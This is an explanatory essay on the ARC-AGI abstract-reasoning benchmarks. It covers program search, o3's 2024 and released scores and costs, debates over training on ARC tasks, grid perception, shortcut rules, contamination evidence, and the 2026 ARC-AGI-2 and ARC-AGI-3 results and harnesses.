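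Programs helped make the ARChitects' training data, since RE-ARC is itself a set of programs. The contest models also trained on ConceptARC and the public evaluation tasks, both of which the team left out of the experiments in its later paper. Another model trained on 200,000 examples from ARC-Heavy, which Li and colleagues had generated with language models. It finished just after the deadline and scored 56.5% on the private set, one point above MindsAI. But training on puzzles that came from programs is different from searching for a program when a new task arrives, so this doesn't support the organisers' statement.

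Good evidence supports the weaker claim that combining the methods helps. Doing so added about 14 points to the score of Li and colleagues' better model and about 10 to that of Akyürek and colleagues' grid predictor. Nobody reported adding a program writer to the ARChitects' system in 2024, so how much it would have gained is unknown.

### Program search since 2024

ARC-AGI-2 was harder for program search because its designers removed the tasks that brute force could solve and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. ARC Prize gave its second paper award of 2025 to Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer for a method in which language models improve their own ability to evolve programs. But Trelis reported in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that two entrants spent three months extending that method to ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set.

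Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, added test-time training to program search. A program that fails a task is still correct for the outputs it does produce, so his system retrains the model on those outputs. This beat pure search with the same number of programs per task, but solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. NVARC, the 2025 winner, did not use program search in its contest run. NVIDIA explained that the heavy reasoning would not fit within Kaggle's time limit, so the team used it beforehand to make synthetic puzzles.

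Larger models did better outside Kaggle. Berman (2025), in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, kept his evolutionary method but had xAI's Grok-4 write instructions in English instead of Python. The system used at most 40 sets of instructions per task and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. English can express rules that are awkward to code, but a model has to carry out the instructions, so checking them against the demonstration pairs is less reliable than running a program. The newer model may also account for much of the gain.

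*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) is the most direct recent test of combining program search with another system. Its program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It evolves short programs that fit the demonstration pairs, using hand-written pattern-matchers to guide the search. On its own, AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, taking 30 seconds of CPU time and costing $0.000035 per task. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

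That is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning 24.03%, but the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference doesn't measure what AlexNot added. With about 120 tasks, a score near 30% also has a standard error of about four points. The running time is less doubtful, since AlexNot finished all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest hardware, which left almost the whole time limit for the neural system.

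## Did o3's score show general intelligence?

In December 2024 a preview version of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI. The version OpenAI released four months later scored 53% on the same tasks and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

### The December 2024 test

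OpenAI chose two settings. In one, o3 produced 6 samples (separate attempts) for each task, and in the other it produced 1,024. The scores and token counts below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
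| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The costs are hypothetical, because OpenAI never sold the preview. They assume the later o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize adopted in December 2025. ARC Prize's own table still lists $167 a task for the third row, which doesn't match the token count. That is ten times the original estimate of about $17 a task, or $6,677 for all 400 tasks (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*), so it is probably left over from a temporary price that ARC Prize used earlier in 2025.

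At either setting, o3 cost more per task than the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people. It also cost about a thousand times as much as the ARChitects' later system, which solved 71.6% of the public tasks at just under 2 cents per task.

The semi-private scores are directly comparable with the 2024 public leaderboard, where Berman's system scored 53.6% and o1-preview 18%. o3's 22-point lead over Berman's system is far too large to be luck. The cheaper o3 run cost less than the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, so o3 took first place there.

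OpenAI's o3 could not win the Kaggle prize because the contest required open code that ran offline on Kaggle's hardware, while OpenAI kept the model secret and ran it on its own computers. The model also never attempted the private tasks that decided the prize.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The public version of o3 came out in April 2025 with three levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low effort and 53% at medium. The medium run was missing seven answers, which counted as wrong. If all seven had been correct, the score would have been 60%.

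At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize kept this result off the leaderboard because the model tended to answer the easier tasks first.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. It had less compute available per task, it could read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview directly on ARC tasks, but not the released model. With so many changes at once, the scores don't show which ones caused the 23-point drop from 75.7% to 53%, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the preview to find out.

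### Did training on ARC tasks produce the score?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. Critics thought this looked like preparation for the test. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, from her newsletter aiguide, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute took Chollet's idea of intelligence to mean that a solver should need little training, either on the domain or on each task.

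Defenders of o3's score replied that the training set is meant to be trained on, and that the scoring tasks follow different rules. The leading Kaggle teams had also trained on that set or on puzzles derived from it.

The ARChitects' results suggest that training on ARC tasks does not achieve much by itself. Their model practised on unlimited examples of all 400 training rules and still solved only 18.3% of the public evaluation tasks before test-time training. The preview of o3 solved 82.8% of them, so its training on 300 ARC tasks is not enough to explain its score. That training may still have helped a stronger model considerably, for instance by teaching it what kinds of rule to expect. This makes the comparison with o1-preview unfair to an unknown degree. Testing the preview without its ARC training would have shown how much the training helped, but ARC Prize had no such model.

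### Can enough computing replace intelligence?

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that ARC-AGI rewards "massive trialling" of known operations. Both worked at Lab42, the Swiss institute that hosted the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. They point out that in every task the solver must combine operations from a small set into the simplest rule that fits the demonstration pairs. The solver never has to decide how to represent the problem, which they consider the harder part of most problem-solving.

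It can also test any number of rules on the demonstration pairs before answering. Most problems in the physical world don't allow this. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a robot can practice in simulation only if its builders already know how its surroundings behave. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 got its score from knowledge and computing power, and that its method could not be a basis for AGI.

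They are right about the format, and in 2020 brute-force searches together solved 49% of the private tasks. But the number of trials explains less of o3's score than they suggest. o3 got 75.7% with six samples per task, while Greenblatt's system got 43% on the same tasks with 2,048 programs from GPT-4o. Each of o3's samples was long enough to contain many discarded ideas, so six samples could amount to dozens of trials, but are unlikely to amount to thousands. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 added 11.8 points, about half of the remaining 24.3.

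Their complaint about efficiency is stronger, because Chollet's definition of intelligence counts the resources a system uses. o3's higher score cost $4,560 a task, about 900 times what a person charged.

### How did o3 find its answers?

Pfister and Jud based their account of o3 on a conjecture by Chollet. In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves the one that fits the prompt, but it cannot combine them into a new program for a new task. He suggested that o3 overcomes this limit by searching over chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Each chain would act as a program written in words, and a second model would evaluate which chains to pursue, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game. Chollet said that this explanation of o3 was speculation.

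OpenAI's simpler account described o1 as a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) presented o3 as a continuation of that work. Such a model can try an idea, detect a mistake and backtrack within a single chain of thought, without a separate search program.

The token counts fit the simpler account a little better. Dividing the semi-private totals by the number of tasks and samples gives

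$$\frac{33.5 \times 10^6}{100 \times 6} \approx 56{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5.7 \times 10^9}{100 \times 1024} \approx 56{,}000$$

tokens per sample. The expensive setting therefore bought more attempts of the same length. Chollet explained the tens of millions of tokens per task as the cost of exploring an enormous number of paths, but they are what 1,024 ordinary attempts add up to. Something still had to choose among the 1,024 answers, and a majority vote could do that without a second model. The totals don't reveal what happened inside each sample, so they can't rule out a search there.

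Chollet had long argued that progress would come from combining language models with program search. If o3 did this, as he conjectured, its score vindicated him. OpenAI's account implies instead that further training gave a language model an ability he had thought such models lacked.

### Do models fail because they can't see the grid?

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar (writing as anokas) argued that language models struggle more with large grids than with hard rules. A model reads a grid as a string of digits, so two cells that touch vertically can be far apart in the text. Bober-Irizar took a task that o1-mini could solve and duplicated every row and column. The rule was no harder for a person, but o1-mini consistently failed the enlarged version. Doubling a 10×10 grid increases the number of cells from 100 to 400 and doubles the distance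 in the text between one row and the next.

If this is right, the low scores of earlier models understated their reasoning ability, and some of o3's improvement may have come from reading long grids more accurately rather than from better reasoning.

Tests with images support the idea that perception matters. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the released o3 a set of simple puzzles both as digits and as images. At medium effort, it solved 77.1% of them as digits and 5.6% as images. When it could also write and run Python code, it solved 29.2% as images and stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so it often stated the right rule but still got the grid wrong.

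Scores also depend on the kind of rule a puzzle uses. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues tested models with downloadable weights on 1,600 new puzzles. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 83% on puzzles about finding the centre of something but only 33% on counting and 36% on telling same from different. Grid size could explain this spread only if the counting and comparison puzzles also have much larger grids.

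### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can produce the correct grid without finding the rule the puzzle's designer intended. To check for this, Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, used ConceptARC, a puzzle set with 480 test cases built around 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside. They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the output grid and the rule in words, and compared the models with people from an earlier study. Team members then judged by hand whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong.

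One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead listed the least frequent colours, sorted them by the digits that represent them and took the second smallest. This rule fitted every demonstration and happened to give the right answer, but it depends on the digits, which are arbitrary labels.

With text input, medium effort and Python, o3 answered 75.6% of the cases correctly, slightly more than people did (73%). About 27% of the correct answers from both o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

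The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take similar shortcuts, but reply that researchers had used scores on the digit version to claim humanlike reasoning.

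A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer. The team found the rule matched the output grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, so it is a reasonable guide. Taken at face value, the results mean o3 used the intended abstraction for nearly three-quarters of its correct answers. This is much better than pattern-matching alone would achieve, but a score based only on the grids overstates how often o3 understood the puzzle as a person would.

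Mondorf and colleagues also tested understanding by giving each puzzle ten test inputs instead of the usual one to three. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten on 93% of puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. Its average score per input was 63.5%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of puzzles ($0.635^{10} \approx 0.01$), so it had evidently learned some rules fully and many others only in part. Ordinary ARC scoring can't distinguish these cases. The results may not apply to o3, since nobody has reported the same test on the December preview.

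### Chollet's verdict

Chollet thought o3 had a new ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Language models' ARC-AGI scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and he believed no amount of extra computing power would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level.

He gave several reasons for not calling o3 AGI. It failed some tasks that people find very easy, and even at the expensive setting it failed about 9% of the public tasks. Early tests also suggested that it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where he expected a smart person to score over 95% without training. ARC-AGI-1 was also becoming saturated, since a large ensemble of Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set. Nobody would call that ensemble generally intelligent, so a score in the eighties could not show that o3 was either.

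He also wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

### Later results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was harder for o3 than Chollet had predicted. The released version scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. ARC Prize estimated, from partial testing, that the preview version scored 4% at its cheaper setting. The released version solved half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but almost none of those in ARC-AGI-2, so its ability to learn rules did not extend to puzzles much harder than the original ones.

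Scores then rose, and evidence grew that models had absorbed the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues describe a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received only grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Its reasoning still used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, so it had evidently learned the code from its training data.

Beger and colleagues measured how much such familiarity might be worth. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public tasks, at medium effort:

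| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Replacing the digits with symbols lowered scores by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks. Some of it may also occur because grids of digits are common in code and data, while grids of punctuation are rare. Even with the symbols, GPT-5.2 solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so familiarity with the usual format accounts for only part of its success.

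ARC-AGI-2 remained unsolved until the end of 2026. ARC Prize released that year's contest results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four Kaggle teams scored above 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026). All the winning systems are open source and run offline.

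These results weaken the claim that high scores require vast computing power, but they also weaken the case that the benchmark measures general ability. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is about twelve times the released o3's score, though on different tasks, and o3 can also write essays and code. A high score is better evidence of general ability when the system was not built for the test. That was mostly true of o3, apart from the 300 training tasks.

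### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, addresses Pfister and Jud's complaint about unlimited trials. It consists of games with no stated rules or goal, and each turn the player sees a 64×64 grid and a list of legal actions. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need when they first play the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system that keeps trying actions until something works gets a low score even if it finishes the game.

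The best semi-private score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol set the record. Much of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and stores its notes. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let the same model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness.

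Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything they had seen so far, and use it to plan. Their harness scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models, partly due to replays. The stronger model replayed any game on which the first scored below 80, and the better result counted. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

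ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. With the Standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The GPT-6 Astra scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and the others from Faisal:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
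| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The Standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies, because every model works under the same conditions. But it is a harsh way to compare models with people, because the model loses its reasoning after every move and a human player doesn't. The Provider Adapter restores the model's memory without supplying a strategy, so the scores near 100% are better evidence of what these models can do.

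The harness of Zeng and colleagues differs because its designers told the models to work like physicists. By September, however, ARC Prize had observed GPT-6 Astra doing something similar, writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state of play. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

By Chollet's 2024 criterion, o3 was not AGI, because ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were easy for people and hard for AI when they appeared. But ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for AI for about 20 months, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary people also find those tasks hard, a low AI score would not be evidence against AGI under Chollet's criterion.
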